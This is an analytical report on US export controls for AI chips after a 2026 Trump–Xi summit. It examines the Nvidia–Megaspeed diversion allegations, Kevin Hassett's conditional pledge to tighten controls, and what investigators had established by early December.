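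Trump described their conversation in an interview with Laura Ingraham's Fox News program. "We spoke the whole evening," he said, and AI was one of the subjects. On the Nvidia affair, he first said, "We did not discuss it," then said he "might have referred to it just briefly", according to AsiaOne's *Trump says he referred to ex-Nvidia boss Huang's situation 'briefly'* (2026). He called Huang's fall a tragedy. He also said he hadn't heard that Alice Huang was a spy. He had been answering questions about that for two days, so he presumably meant that nobody had told him it was established.

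In the same interview, Trump said he didn't want to tell a company like Nvidia that it could make chips but not sell them, according to *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok* (Diniar, 2026), an Indonesian account based on Reuters. He said that in two or three years, if he was still in office, he would let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China because it would have a newer product by then. His term ends in January 2029, about two years and two months after the interview, so he would have little time to keep this promise.

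CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* reports that Trump also promised the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he would block any "globalist regulation" of AI. He was rejecting international rules, so the promise had no direct bearing on export controls, which the US imposes by itself.

### The meeting on November 19

Trump's formal talks with Xi took place on Thursday afternoon at Kylin Villa, a secluded state guesthouse, and lasted about an hour. The November rule took effect the same day. Trump sat between Bessent and Rubio, who had both pushed for the new restrictions and were the American officials most closely associated with them.

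In his opening remarks, Trump spoke warmly of his "very special relationship" with Xi and said the two countries would never have a problem as long as they were both in charge. According to Ng, Trump wanted China to buy more from American farmers and talked about keeping oil and gas moving through the Strait of Hormuz and stopping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Xi spoke of managing differences and said Trump's efforts would "go down in history". Ng doesn't report either man mentioning chips in these remarks.

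A Bloomberg reporter raised the scandal while Trump stood with Xi, calling out, "President Trump, has Jensen Huang been disloyal to the United States?" Stevenson (2026), in *US reporter booted from talks after asking Trump about Jensen Huang*, reproduces the account that journalists traveling with Trump sent to their colleagues, but records no answer from Trump.

Chinese officials hushed a second reporter who began to ask a question. They passed on a warning that "yelling questions is considered extremely rude" and that they would remove reporters who did so. The pool report said the Bloomberg reporter would "likely" miss the next event, a three-way meeting with Russian President Vladimir Putin, and that the White House was still trying to get her in. Stevenson's headline and first sentence describe her as "booted" from the talks, which is a stronger claim than the one in the pool report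 he quotes.

Stevenson writes that the question about Huang offended the officials. The pool report doesn't quite support that either, since the officials complained about shouting and stopped the second reporter before anyone heard the whole question. They may also have disliked the subject, since a question about whether an American executive had been disloyal, asked in front of the leader of the country he had allegedly helped, would have embarrassed most hosts.

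The White House's effort on her behalf was somewhat out of character. In September, Trump had banned several outlets from the press pool, and the television networks responded by refusing to cover Xi's visit to Washington live.

### The press conference on November 20

Trump didn't formally take questions in China at the end of the trip, although presidents usually do on foreign visits, according to *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin* (Ordoñez, 2026). He waited until Friday, when he was back at the White House with Rubio beside him.

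A reporter asked Trump whether he was considering easing the bans on chip exports after meeting Xi. "We're talking about a very comprehensive deal with China," he replied. He later said of the chips, "We want only older chips, and we don't mind if none go." But he argued that if Americans didn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". AsiaOne's *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026) adds that he gave no details of the agreement under discussion.

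The two halves of his answer about older chips are in tension. If selling them stops China from developing its own, as Jensen Huang had long argued, the US should care a great deal if China buys none. Trump's indifference did fit the situation, however, because Nvidia had announced three days earlier that it was no longer shipping H200s to China.

### Older chips and the best chips

Trump's remarks amount to a policy of letting China buy older American chips but not the best ones. He was more specific on November 23, when he spoke to CNBC after Nvidia reinstated Huang. He said Nvidia could sell "the 200s and older", apparently meaning the H200, but not Blackwell, according to the transcript in *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026).

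This matches the existing rules and the November rule, so Trump could be friendly to Xi and defend chip sales without contradicting anything his administration had done that week.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as older. The January rule sets fixed performance limits, which the B200 far exceeds, but Trump's standard changes whenever Nvidia releases a better chip. His standard can't depend on age alone, because by the time of the Shenzhen summit, Blackwell was already older than the H200 had been when Trump agreed to sell it to China. Nvidia announced the H200 in November 2023, about two years before Trump approved it, and Blackwell in March 2024.

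Trump seems to mean that China should always be some distance behind what American companies can buy. This makes more sense as a way to keep a commercial lead than as a way to limit what China's military can do, because a Blackwell chip would be just as useful for training a military model in 2028 as it is in 2026. Still, a fixed limit becomes less useful as China's own chips improve. The best version of Trump's position would raise the limit as Chinese chips catch up, but he tied the change to Nvidia's next product.

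He also gave estimates of Blackwell's lead that are hard to reconcile. In the Fox interview, he said the chip was about ten years ahead of others, but on CNBC he wavered between ten years and "2, 3, 4". If the lead is really ten years, there would be no need to give it up after two or three. He stressed that nobody can copy Blackwell, but the main worry about selling it is that Chinese companies and the military would use it, which doesn't require copying it.

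Trump was wrong about China when he called the H200 "semi-obsolete" and said there was "not even a big market for it". The price of H200 servers there had risen sharply. His belief was convenient because it implied that selling the chip would be harmless.

No official decision backs up Trump's remark about selling Blackwell later. The remark still matters because a Chinese company that expects to be able to buy the chips in 2028 has less reason to invest in a domestic replacement, which is what supporters of chip sales want. It also signals to Beijing that the ban is negotiable, which his officials had just denied.

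### Whether chips or Nvidia came up with Xi

Trump's accounts of what he told Xi about Huang changed. He told Fox that he had mentioned the matter to Xi "briefly" if at all, but later said on CNBC that he had spoken with Xi "at length about Jensen". Both accounts could be true, because Fox broadcast the interview before the formal talks, on Wednesday evening in the United States and Thursday morning in Shenzhen. The first answer therefore covers only the dinner, and the longer conversation could have taken place on November 19. Diniar's article obscures this sequence by dating the dinner to Thursday.

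The conversation may not have been long. Trump said Xi "doesn't really know" Huang and knew little more than that he was brilliant, which would have left little to discuss. Trump also had a use for the story by Monday, when he was defending Huang's return and cited Xi's praise as evidence of Huang's value. Xi's praise was an odd choice of evidence, since Chinese intelligence had allegedly targeted Huang.

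Trump told CNBC that they "talked about Jensen". He didn't say whether he had asked about Alice Huang, the subject his officials had expected him to avoid.

Export controls are harder to place in the talks. The public accounts differ mostly in what they leave out:

| Subject | US officials, before the trip | Trump, afterward | Chinese readout, as summarized by China Money Network |
|---|---|---|---|
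| Export controls | "We do not negotiate" them | Asked about easing bans, spoke of a "very comprehensive deal" | No specific mention |
| The Huang affair | Did not expect Trump to raise the allegations about Alice Huang | Spoke of Jensen Huang "briefly" at the dinner; later said "at length" | No mention |
| AI | A separate dialogue involving Bessent | Discussed with Xi at the dinner | More cooperation |
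| Disagreements in general | Continuing work on the existing trade agreement | Never a problem while he and Xi are in charge | Manage them so that they don't escalate |

China's official readout of the meeting describes the talks as "positive and constructive" and includes a promise of an action plan for stable relations. It doesn't mention chips, but this is weak evidence that nobody raised them, because a readout is a summary and governments choose what to include. Xi's line about disagreements that the two sides can't resolve immediately could easily refer to chips, but it could also refer to Taiwan or tariffs.

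The White House account is less detailed, consisting mainly of what officials said in advance and what Trump said later. His answer about a comprehensive deal is the closest thing to an American statement that chips came up. He may only have been dodging the question, since he often talks about big deals and didn't say that export controls were part of this one.

Even so, Xi or one of his officials probably raised the controls. China's Commerce Ministry had already called for consultation over the new rule, and the Americans who had pushed for it were in the room. It would have been strange for Xi to spend an evening and an afternoon with Trump, partly discussing AI, without complaining.

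That wouldn't prove the senior official wrong, because listening to a complaint isn't negotiating, and no account describes Trump offering to relax the rule. The official's statement would be false only if the administration traded a change in the controls for something else, and by early December there was no public sign that it had.

### What each side wanted

Both governments had reasons to avoid a fight that week. Their trade truce, which had paused the tariff war of 2025, was due to expire on January 10, 2027. Trump and Xi were due to meet in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, where they could extend it.

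Trump mostly wanted things that were easy to announce. He wanted China to buy more farm products, and he praised the Board of Trade, a body that the two countries had set up after the May summit to manage trade. It had held its first meeting by video on November 13. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls. He thought a deal would also help Trump after the Republicans' midterm losses, particularly in agricultural states.

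Xi wanted the restrictions to stop getting tighter, and he wanted the tariff cuts the two countries had already discussed. They had a framework for reducing tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods, but China Money Network reports that the first readouts from Shenzhen included no starting date.

China's strongest leverage was its control of critical minerals. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, and the suspension was due to expire later in November. Manufacturers use these materials in products such as radar chips, infrared optics and ammunition. China could easily retaliate without announcing a new countermeasure, by letting the suspension lapse and attributing the ban's return to the scheduled expiry.

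The US therefore had a reason to be careful, which makes Lutnick's fear of a trade war look less foolish. But the deadlines limited China too. Cutting off the minerals in November would have spoiled the December meeting and risked the truce that Xi wanted to extend. Ryan Hass, a Brookings Institution scholar who had advised President Obama on China, said before the summit that Beijing wanted to "prolong this fragile stability for as long as they can", according to The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026).

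This helps explain why the administration could issue the November rule three days before the summit without wrecking it. The truce made each new restriction riskier, but it also gave China a reason to tolerate one.

### Whether Trump's warmth weakened the curbs

Analysts disagreed about how the friendliness in Shenzhen would affect the chip dispute, but none quoted in the coverage said it had already changed the rule.

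Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, gave the most optimistic reading for Beijing. "Trump is Xi's best option," she told China Money Network. In her account, Chinese officials blame the latest restrictions partly on divisions inside the administration, so they have a reason to stay close to the president and "negotiate night and day" with the China-friendly members of his team. On this view, good relations with Trump are a way to prevent further restrictions.

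Zhu Feng, dean of the School of International Studies at Nanjing University, thought the meeting would achieve much less. He called it the friendliest of the year between the two leaders, but said it would "not alter the fundamental choices the US has made" to compete with China. He also thought Huang's downfall could lead to further escalation over technology.

Commerce's actions after the summit fit Zhu's view better. Within days, it had blacklisted Megaspeed, the company at the center of the dispute, and it left the November rule in force. The blacklisting would have been odd if Trump had privately promised Xi to hold back.

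Garcia Herrero's argument could still prove right, because the November rule gives the administration plenty of room to be lenient without changing the text. If Trump wanted to please Xi before Miami, approving more rental licenses would be much less visible than withdrawing the rule. His remarks about a comprehensive deal and future Blackwell sales give Chinese companies some reason to hope for this, and may leave BIS officials unsure how strict he wants them to be.

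The summit's friendly tone may also have made the restrictions easier to keep. Xi could tell people at home that relations with the US were stable, and the meeting gave him an excuse not to carry out the countermeasures his government had threatened. A hostile summit might have forced both leaders to show more resolve.

Congress could still tighten chip controls despite the two presidents' friendliness. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention research organization, told China Money Network that both presidents were strengthening their personal ties before a more confrontational period. Democrats had won the midterms and would take control in January, days before the truce was due to expire. They were already signaling that they would press for stricter controls on advanced chips, and Yang said Beijing sensed "a storm coming in the next few weeks".

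Republicans were also moving toward tighter export controls. Critics of China in Congress had used the Huang affair to promote three bills that would further restrict technology exports, The Business Times reports. Trump could veto a bill, but he would then have to explain why he was protecting chip sales to China during a scandal about chips reaching China.

Trump had become more dismissive of the security concerns by the time he spoke to CNBC on November 23. The interviewer asked about a *New York Times* report that Alice Huang had been in contact with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security during the alleged affair. "Well, who isn't in contact?" Trump said, noting that he had just met China's president himself. The comparison is poor because a president talks to foreign leaders openly as part of his job. Contact with an intelligence officer is a good reason to investigate someone,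 even though it doesn't prove that they are a spy.

Trump said the larger threat was "losing the brain power of somebody like Jensen". He also confirmed that his administration had assured Nvidia's board about national security, "at least with everything we know". A week earlier, he had said the government still needed to determine whether Alice Huang was a spy, and he didn't tell CNBC that it had.

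## Hassett's November 29 pledge and whether chips reached China

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on Friday, November 20, after flying back from Asia with Trump, that "the proper chip restrictions are in place." On November 29, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told CNN that something had to be "tightened up" if Nvidia's best chips had ended up in the wrong hands. News reports treated this as a pledge to strengthen export controls, but it was a weak one because it depended on whether the chips had been diverted, which the government had been investigating since 2024 and had never publicly confirmed.

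### What Hassett promised

On CNN's *State of the Union* on November 29, Jake Tapper played clips of Republicans questioning Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia and asked Hassett how supporting Huang fit with keeping advanced technology from China. "I'm sorry that you're confused about this," Hassett replied (Williams, 2026, *Tapper Presses Hassett Over Trump's Nvidia CEO Support*). He said the policy was to let American companies sell older generations of chips abroad while restricting the most advanced ones. Trump had made the same distinction after the Shenzhen summit.

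*White House Downplays Nvidia Chip-Leak Risk* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Hassett's remarks on leaks most fully. He said that, to the extent that "the greatest chips, the latest chips" had got "into bad hands", this was "something that absolutely has to be tightened up if that's true". He also suggested that only "a few of them" would have leaked.

Hassett stated the condition twice in one sentence and didn't commit anyone to act. Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, says that export controls "will be" tightened if officials confirm the leak. That is firmer than Hassett's "has to be", which describes a need without specifying who will meet it or when.

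His second promise was about Nvidia's next generation of chips. He said that better chips would soon supersede today's best ones and would get "even closer scrutiny". *Kevin Hassett Pretty Sure America Has Much Cooler Chips* (Mora, 2026), a hostile blog post, quotes the exchange at length and includes no condition on this promise. Bloomberg also reported, as a separate point, that procedures would be more rigorous for sales of the next generation. The closer scrutiny therefore seems to apply whether or not any chips reached China.

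But the administration could keep this promise without doing anything new. The November rule covers any AI chip powerful enough to need a license for China, which will include whatever Nvidia sells after Blackwell. Exporters will need licenses to send those chips to Malaysia or Singapore as soon as they go on sale, whereas they did not need them for most of the time Blackwell has been on sale.

### Government controls or Nvidia's safeguards

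Reports differ on whose controls Hassett wanted to tighten. Bloomberg took him to mean US export controls. EconoTimes' *Hassett Says Nvidia Safeguards Should Tighten If Chips Reached Wrong Hands* (2026) took him to mean Nvidia's own protections. The sentence Faisal quotes mentions neither.

The EconoTimes reading seems to result from rewriting. The outlet's first article on the interview, *Hassett Defends Trump's Nvidia Intervention Ahead of Huang Hearings* (2026), said only that a leak would require "tighter safeguards". The same reporter's article the next morning described the safeguards as Nvidia's but quoted nothing new from Hassett.

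Hassett more likely meant the government's controls than Nvidia's. Tapper had asked about the administration's policy, Hassett had just described it, and Williams also took him to mean enforcement of the export restrictions. But he could have meant Nvidia's controls, because members of Congress were asking about them that weekend, and the company's board had announced a committee on export controls and a search for a chief compliance officer six days earlier.

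If Hassett did mean the government, he must have been talking mainly about enforcement or sales to third countries. The US already forbids sales of Blackwell chips to China, so the basic prohibition can't be tightened further. BIS could inspect more data centers, blacklist more companies, or add countries to the list of five in the November rule, but Hassett didn't mention any of these.

The Commerce Department, not Hassett, runs export policy. If the Axios account of the earlier delays is right, Commerce had failed to carry out three approvals from the president himself, and an adviser's remark on a Sunday talk show has much less force than a presidential approval.

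### Playing down a leak

Hassett spent more of his time that day arguing that a leak would not matter much. PBS News' *Top Trump economic adviser downplays security risk of Huang affair* (2026) reports that he defended the administration on two television programs and downplayed the possible consequences of Huang's reinstatement. Scripps News' *White House downplays security risk of Jensen Huang's affair* (2026), a later version of the Associated Press story, attributes the message to White House officials in general.

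He argued that chips improve so quickly that losing some would mean only "a short-term closing of a big advantage that the US has". On CBS's *Face the Nation*, he added that Nvidia sells the vast majority of its chips in the United States.

The AI race depends largely on how much computing power each side has, and a few thousand smuggled chips are trivial compared with what American companies buy every month. If the leak was really that small, it would be reasonable not to treat it as a disaster.

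But Hassett gave no evidence that it was small. Even "a few" can matter, because BIS set the threshold for "significant" computing power in its November rule at the equivalent of about 333 Nvidia B200s, and a single shipment could exceed that.

The claim that the chips would soon be outdated is even weaker. A chip keeps working after a better one comes out, and in October 2026 Chinese buyers were paying three times as much for H200 servers as they had a year earlier, when the H200 was already two years old. If obsolescence made leaks harmless, the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China, which Hassett defended in the same interview, would also have little point.

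He also referred to "the latest chips" when he talked about tightening, but to "previous-generation chips" when he offered reassurance. He may have meant that the latest chips will soon be the previous generation, which is how Faisal understood him. Otherwise, he was saying that leaks of older chips are tolerable and only leaks of the newest ones call for action. This distinction matters because the most detailed allegation about chips reaching China concerns older ones.

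When Tapper asked whether officials had shared classified information with Nvidia's board, Hassett answered, "I wasn't involved in those conversations." He was talking about the board rather than the smuggling case, but his answer makes it less likely that he knew the intelligence well, which is another reason not to put much weight on his estimate.

### Whether Bessent and Hassett contradicted each other

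The cabinet secretary's statement that the restrictions were adequate is mostly compatible with the White House adviser's later suggestion that they might not be, because the two men had different chips in mind.

Bessent was answering a question about the sale of older Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press report that PBS News published on November 21, though his quoted words don't mention older chips. The timing fits, since the House Foreign Affairs Committee had released the H200 license records the day before. Hassett was talking about the newest chips reaching China without permission. One can consistently think that the US should keep licensing H200s and do more to stop people smuggling Blackwells.

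Bessent's statement is harder to reconcile with his own complaint a week earlier, on November 13, that Treasury and other departments had wanted Megaspeed blacklisted for months. Megaspeed still wasn't on the Entity List on November 20, so by his own standard at least one proper restriction was missing. Commerce filed the listing the following Monday, so he may have known it was coming.

Hassett and Bessent disagreed about Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bessent had blamed Commerce on television for delaying the listing, and Trump had allowed that Lutnick "might have delayed it". Hassett denied that Commerce had held up the listing and said the department had referred the matter to the Justice Department long before. His answer put the White House closer to Lutnick's version of events than Trump had been.

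### The $4.8 billion and the $7.5 billion

Hassett's condition was about advanced chips in general, but nearly everyone that weekend had Megaspeed in mind. Several dollar figures for its business were in circulation, and they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures | Period | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.6 billion | Nvidia processors that Megaspeed bought | 2023–2025 | C4ADS, a research group |
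| More than $4.8 billion | Nvidia chips that Megaspeed bought | Since June 2024 | *The New York Times* |
| At least $7.5 billion | Nvidia chip shipments to China that Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang allegedly aided | Not given | Press allegations that Reuters summarized on November 10 |
| About 240,000 chips | H100s, H200s and some A100s that Alice Huang allegedly helped move into China | Not given | The Information |

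The two lower figures are estimates of purchases and don't show that any chips went to China. Megaspeed could have bought $4.8 billion of chips and kept all of them in Southeast Asia. The gap between the two figures is small and probably comes from different methods, although it is odd that the *Times* found more purchases in a shorter period. Cameron writes that Megaspeed bought Nvidia chips until mid-2025, so nearly all of the *Times*'s total would fall within about a year.

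The $7.5 billion is a claim about deliveries to China, and Megaspeed's $4.8 billion can't account for all of it unless the two figures use very different prices. The more natural explanation is that other companies were involved. ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia faces deepening scrutiny over China chip ties, CEO affair* (2026), a copy of a Reuters article, cites The Information's report that Alice Huang, her husband and her sister built a network of companies in China and Singapore to acquire Nvidia chips. The article also says Megaspeed was linked to Century Litong, a company in China that became one of Nvidia's preferred cloud partners in 2023, which gave it priority access to Nvidia's chips.

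Dividing $7.5 billion by 240,000 chips gives

$$\frac{\$7{,}500{,}000{,}000}{240{,}000} = \$31{,}250$$

per chip, which is a plausible price for an H100. The two figures therefore probably describe the same alleged shipments. Adding the $4.8 billion to the $7.5 billion would be a mistake, since some of the chips Megaspeed bought may be among those that allegedly went to China.

If The Information is right, this trade was worth more than twice Nvidia's total licensed H200 sales to China through October 25, 2026, which came to less than $3.3 billion. Some of the chips ultimately served Alibaba, Tencent and smaller Chinese AI laboratories, according to the report. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

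Even so, it might not meet Hassett's condition. The A100, H100 and H200 all predate Blackwell, and the administration was licensing the H200 for China by early 2026. The H100 was Nvidia's leading data center chip when Megaspeed began buying in 2023, so one could fairly say the latest chips of the time had reached China. But someone who thinks leaks of previous-generation chips do only short-term damage could easily say the condition had not been met.

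### The evidence for Blackwell

The public evidence that Blackwell chips in particular reached China is much weaker. Faisal reports that US officials suspect Alice Huang of helping to smuggle them there while she was Megaspeed's chief executive. He doesn't say how many chips were involved or when they were shipped.

Accounts differ on when Alice Huang led Megaspeed. According to some, she led it for only some months in 2023, before Nvidia had announced Blackwell. But ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes her as chief executive when American and Singaporean officials interviewed her in June 2025. Faisal's suspicion, as worded, is possible only if she held the job that late. Her role is also in dispute, since Singapore suspected her of giving the authorities inaccurate information about it.

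Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican on the Banking Committee, said on November 29 that Congress needed to know whether Nvidia could account for chips that had apparently gone missing. Neither EconoTimes report of his remarks says how many chips were missing or who had counted them.

Missing chips would be good evidence that something had gone wrong, but they wouldn't show where the chips went. A data center might have moved machines to another site or sold them to a buyer in a third country, which could break the export rules without helping China. The allegation that chips from Megaspeed went to China comes mainly from C4ADS and unnamed officials.

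### What the investigations have established

Commerce opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, and Justice later took the lead in a criminal case. In a joint statement on November 17, 2026, the two departments promised to bring "the full extent of the law against Megaspeed for any criminal conduct", according to Public Trust Tracker. That wording does not assert that Megaspeed committed a crime. As of December 1, no charges against Megaspeed were public.

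Hassett said on CNN that Commerce had referred the matter to Justice "about a year and a half ago", or around May 2025. According to the *Times*, however, BIS agents were still handling the case that August, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) relays the newspaper's report that Justice had asked for the case. If so, prosecutors took the case over, rather than Commerce pushing it forward with a referral.

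The date Hassett gave also makes his "if that's true" seem odd. By his account, prosecutors had been investigating the question for eighteen months, and the White House was either still waiting for an answer or unwilling to give one.

The lack of charges is only weak evidence that no chips were diverted. Prosecutors would have to use records and witnesses in several countries to prove that particular people knowingly broke US law. Cases like that are slow even when the defendants are guilty.

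Singapore's inquiry doesn't settle the matter either. Its authorities investigated Megaspeed in 2025 over possible false declarations and did not find a crime, but breaking American export rules isn't necessarily a crime in Singapore. They may also have lacked some of the evidence. Public Trust Tracker, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that Singapore asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance".

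This seems to conflict with the joint statement, which describes American agents and Singaporean police inspecting Megaspeed together in June 2025, but both can be true because the inspection took place three months before the request. The two governments may have cooperated well while Commerce ran the case and less well once Justice was preparing a prosecution. Either way, Singapore had access to the company, the US had Nvidia's sales records and the intelligence, and the two governments don't seem to have fully combined what they had.

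#### What the blacklisting says about diversion

The Entity List rule of November 23, which Commerce filed hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, is the closest thing to an official finding. It covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, but didn't state in the rule that any diversion took place.

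BIS may have chosen this wording to avoid complicating the criminal case, or it may have lacked proof. The rule is good evidence that officials from several departments took the suspicion seriously, since an interdepartmental committee decided on the listing, but it is little help in judging whether the suspicion was correct.

BIS acted on the basis of risk alone when it required the listed companies to get a license for everything covered by US export regulations, with a presumption of denial. Six days later, Hassett made further tightening depend on whether a leak had actually happened. The export control system doesn't require proof of a leak, so the administration could have tightened the controls immediately.

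One of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews.com. The government had approved 75,000 H200s for Alibaba by May, so if the report is right, it then blacklisted part of the same group in November over the risk that it would divert chips. That makes the "low" diversion risk on the H200 applications look even less convincing, though the two decisions aren't strictly inconsistent, because BIS can trust a parent company with one kind of chip in one place and distrust its subsidiary elsewhere.

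### What Megaspeed and Nvidia say

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable American and local laws on shipments of advanced technology, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). This would be true if the company only rented computing power to Chinese customers, which was legal under BIS's published opinions until November 19, but false if it sent restricted chips to China without a license.

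Nvidia says it has never found evidence of anyone smuggling its chips to China. According to Cameron, Nvidia also says that Megaspeed belongs entirely to a company based outside China and has no Chinese shareholders.

Neither point is very reassuring, because a seller that relies on its customers' paperwork can miss smuggling for a long time, and the company's nationality doesn't show where its chips are. The claim about shareholders also conflicts with the Reuters article, which reports that Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen, became Megaspeed's controlling shareholder. Nvidia could still be right if she had sold her stake before its review or held it through a company outside China, but its statement would then be almost useless as a check on Chinese influence.

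Nvidia nonetheless stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, shortly after Commerce asked for the sales records. The company would have been foolish to keep supplying a customer under federal investigation, so stopping doesn't amount to an admission.

Nvidia said that its sales to China had dropped to "zero" after the US tightened restrictions in early 2025. Culper Research, a short seller that stood to profit if Nvidia's shares fell, claimed that China still drove more than 20 percent of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026. Nvidia was counting chips it sold to China, while Culper was counting demand from Chinese companies, including demand that allegedly came through Megaspeed. Chinese demand could account for that much of the revenue without any smuggling if the customers rented the chips in other countries.

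### Huang before Congress

Huang spoke to investigators from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the House Intelligence Committee, and the House Select Committee on China on December 1. Two days later he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee at a hearing titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage: Oversight of US Export Controls".

The exchanges about Alice Huang drew the most attention. *'What Was the First Clue, Sherlock?'* (Bolt, 2026) summarizes the hearing as Senator John Kennedy grilling Huang on the China spy allegations. Huang's answers about her access to his devices are relevant to whether Nvidia's information leaked, but not to whether chips went to China.

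The two questions could still be connected. Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to know whether Alice Huang had pressed Jensen Huang to sell to companies that could pass chips on to China. The Information had reported that Alice Huang used her ties to Nvidia to secure supplies when orders for restricted chips stalled. If Jensen Huang intervened in those orders, Nvidia's internal messages should show it and would be better evidence than his memory.

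Even a categorical denial by Huang that chips had been diverted would be weak evidence. He had a strong interest in denying it, and once chips leave for a customer's data center, he knows only what Nvidia learns from its own checks. An admission would be much stronger evidence because it would be against his interest.

Alice Huang would be a more useful witness on the chips than Jensen Huang. Himes said before the hearings that he was "a lot less interested in Jensen Huang" than in her. But Reuters could not establish where she was in November.

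### Who could confirm that chips reached China

Hassett didn't say whose confirmation he would accept. The Justice Department is the obvious candidate, but it doesn't comment on ongoing investigations. Sargent (2026), in *Trump Nvidia Mess Suddenly Worsens Amid Kevin Hassett's On-Air Slip-Up*, a critical opinion piece, asks whether the department had seriously investigated the Huang affair before Trump pressed for his return, and says Attorney General Todd Blanche "wouldn't say". Blanche's silence may reflect the usual policy. Even so, the White House was asking the public to wait for confirmation from a department that could stay quiet for years.

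An indictment would set out the government's evidence but would still be an allegation. A conviction or guilty plea would be much stronger evidence. The case would not have to involve Megaspeed, because Hassett referred to the latest chips without naming a company. Prosecutors had already brought charges in other chip-smuggling cases, and proof in any of them that Blackwell chips had reached China would meet the condition in his pledge.

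Intelligence agencies could confirm it faster. Hassett said that much of the intelligence was "highly classified", so officials may already have known the answer and been unable to release it. But if the finding stayed classified, the administration could decide whether its own condition had been met without outsiders being able to check.

The most direct method would be to compare Nvidia's sales records with the machines in Megaspeed's data centers. BIS has asked for the records and has inspected Megaspeed. A full count would need cooperation from Malaysia and other countries that host the servers. It would show how many chips were missing, but investigators would then have to trace them. Nvidia's own inquiry, led by the former prosecutor Joon H. Kim, might help with the sales records, although Nvidia has an obvious reason to prefer a reassuring result.

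### Whether rented computing would count

Whether the condition was met depends largely on whether a Chinese company that uses a chip in Malaysia has got its "hands" on it. In ordinary English it hasn't, since the words Faisal quotes suggest physical possession. On that reading, nobody had publicly proved that the condition was met.

Williams gives a broader version, in which Hassett said that enforcement would have to be stronger if restricted chips had reached unauthorized recipients, "including indirectly through data centers". This paraphrase could refer to data centers that order chips and secretly send them on to China, which would be diversion, or to data centers that keep the chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

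If Hassett meant rentals too, there was little left to confirm. The Associated Press describes Megaspeed as a company whose computing power Chinese firms use remotely, and BIS had written a 132-page rule because Chinese companies were renting advanced chips abroad. The old regulations allowed these rentals, so the customers weren't "unauthorized" at the time. But their legality makes little difference to the goal of limiting China's AI development, because a model trained on rented Blackwells is as good as one trained on smuggled ones.

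If Hassett's pledge is read broadly, its condition had been met before he spoke, and the administration had already responded with the November rule. On the narrow reading, he promised to act on something that might take years to prove. He most likely hadn't thought about the distinction, as he was defending Trump in a hostile interview and "tightened up" was a natural thing to say.

### What the administration had done by early December

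Neither of the two new restrictions in November resulted from Hassett's pledge. BIS released the November rule thirteen days before the interview, and Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed six days before it. Hassett spoke about what would have to happen if a leak turned out to be real, which suggests he meant further measures. A generous reader could still take his remark as a summary of work already in progress, since both restrictions fit his description of tighter controls.

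By early December, the administration had not announced a new rule citing Hassett's remark, said it had confirmed a leak, or described what the closer scrutiny of Nvidia's next chips would involve. This doesn't show that he was insincere, because a week is a short time to write a regulation. Commerce had taken about six months to blacklist one company after Trump reportedly first approved the blacklisting.

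Some members of Congress didn't think they had to wait. On the day of Hassett's interviews, Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Trump had created a national security risk by intervening for Huang. He promised a bipartisan response.
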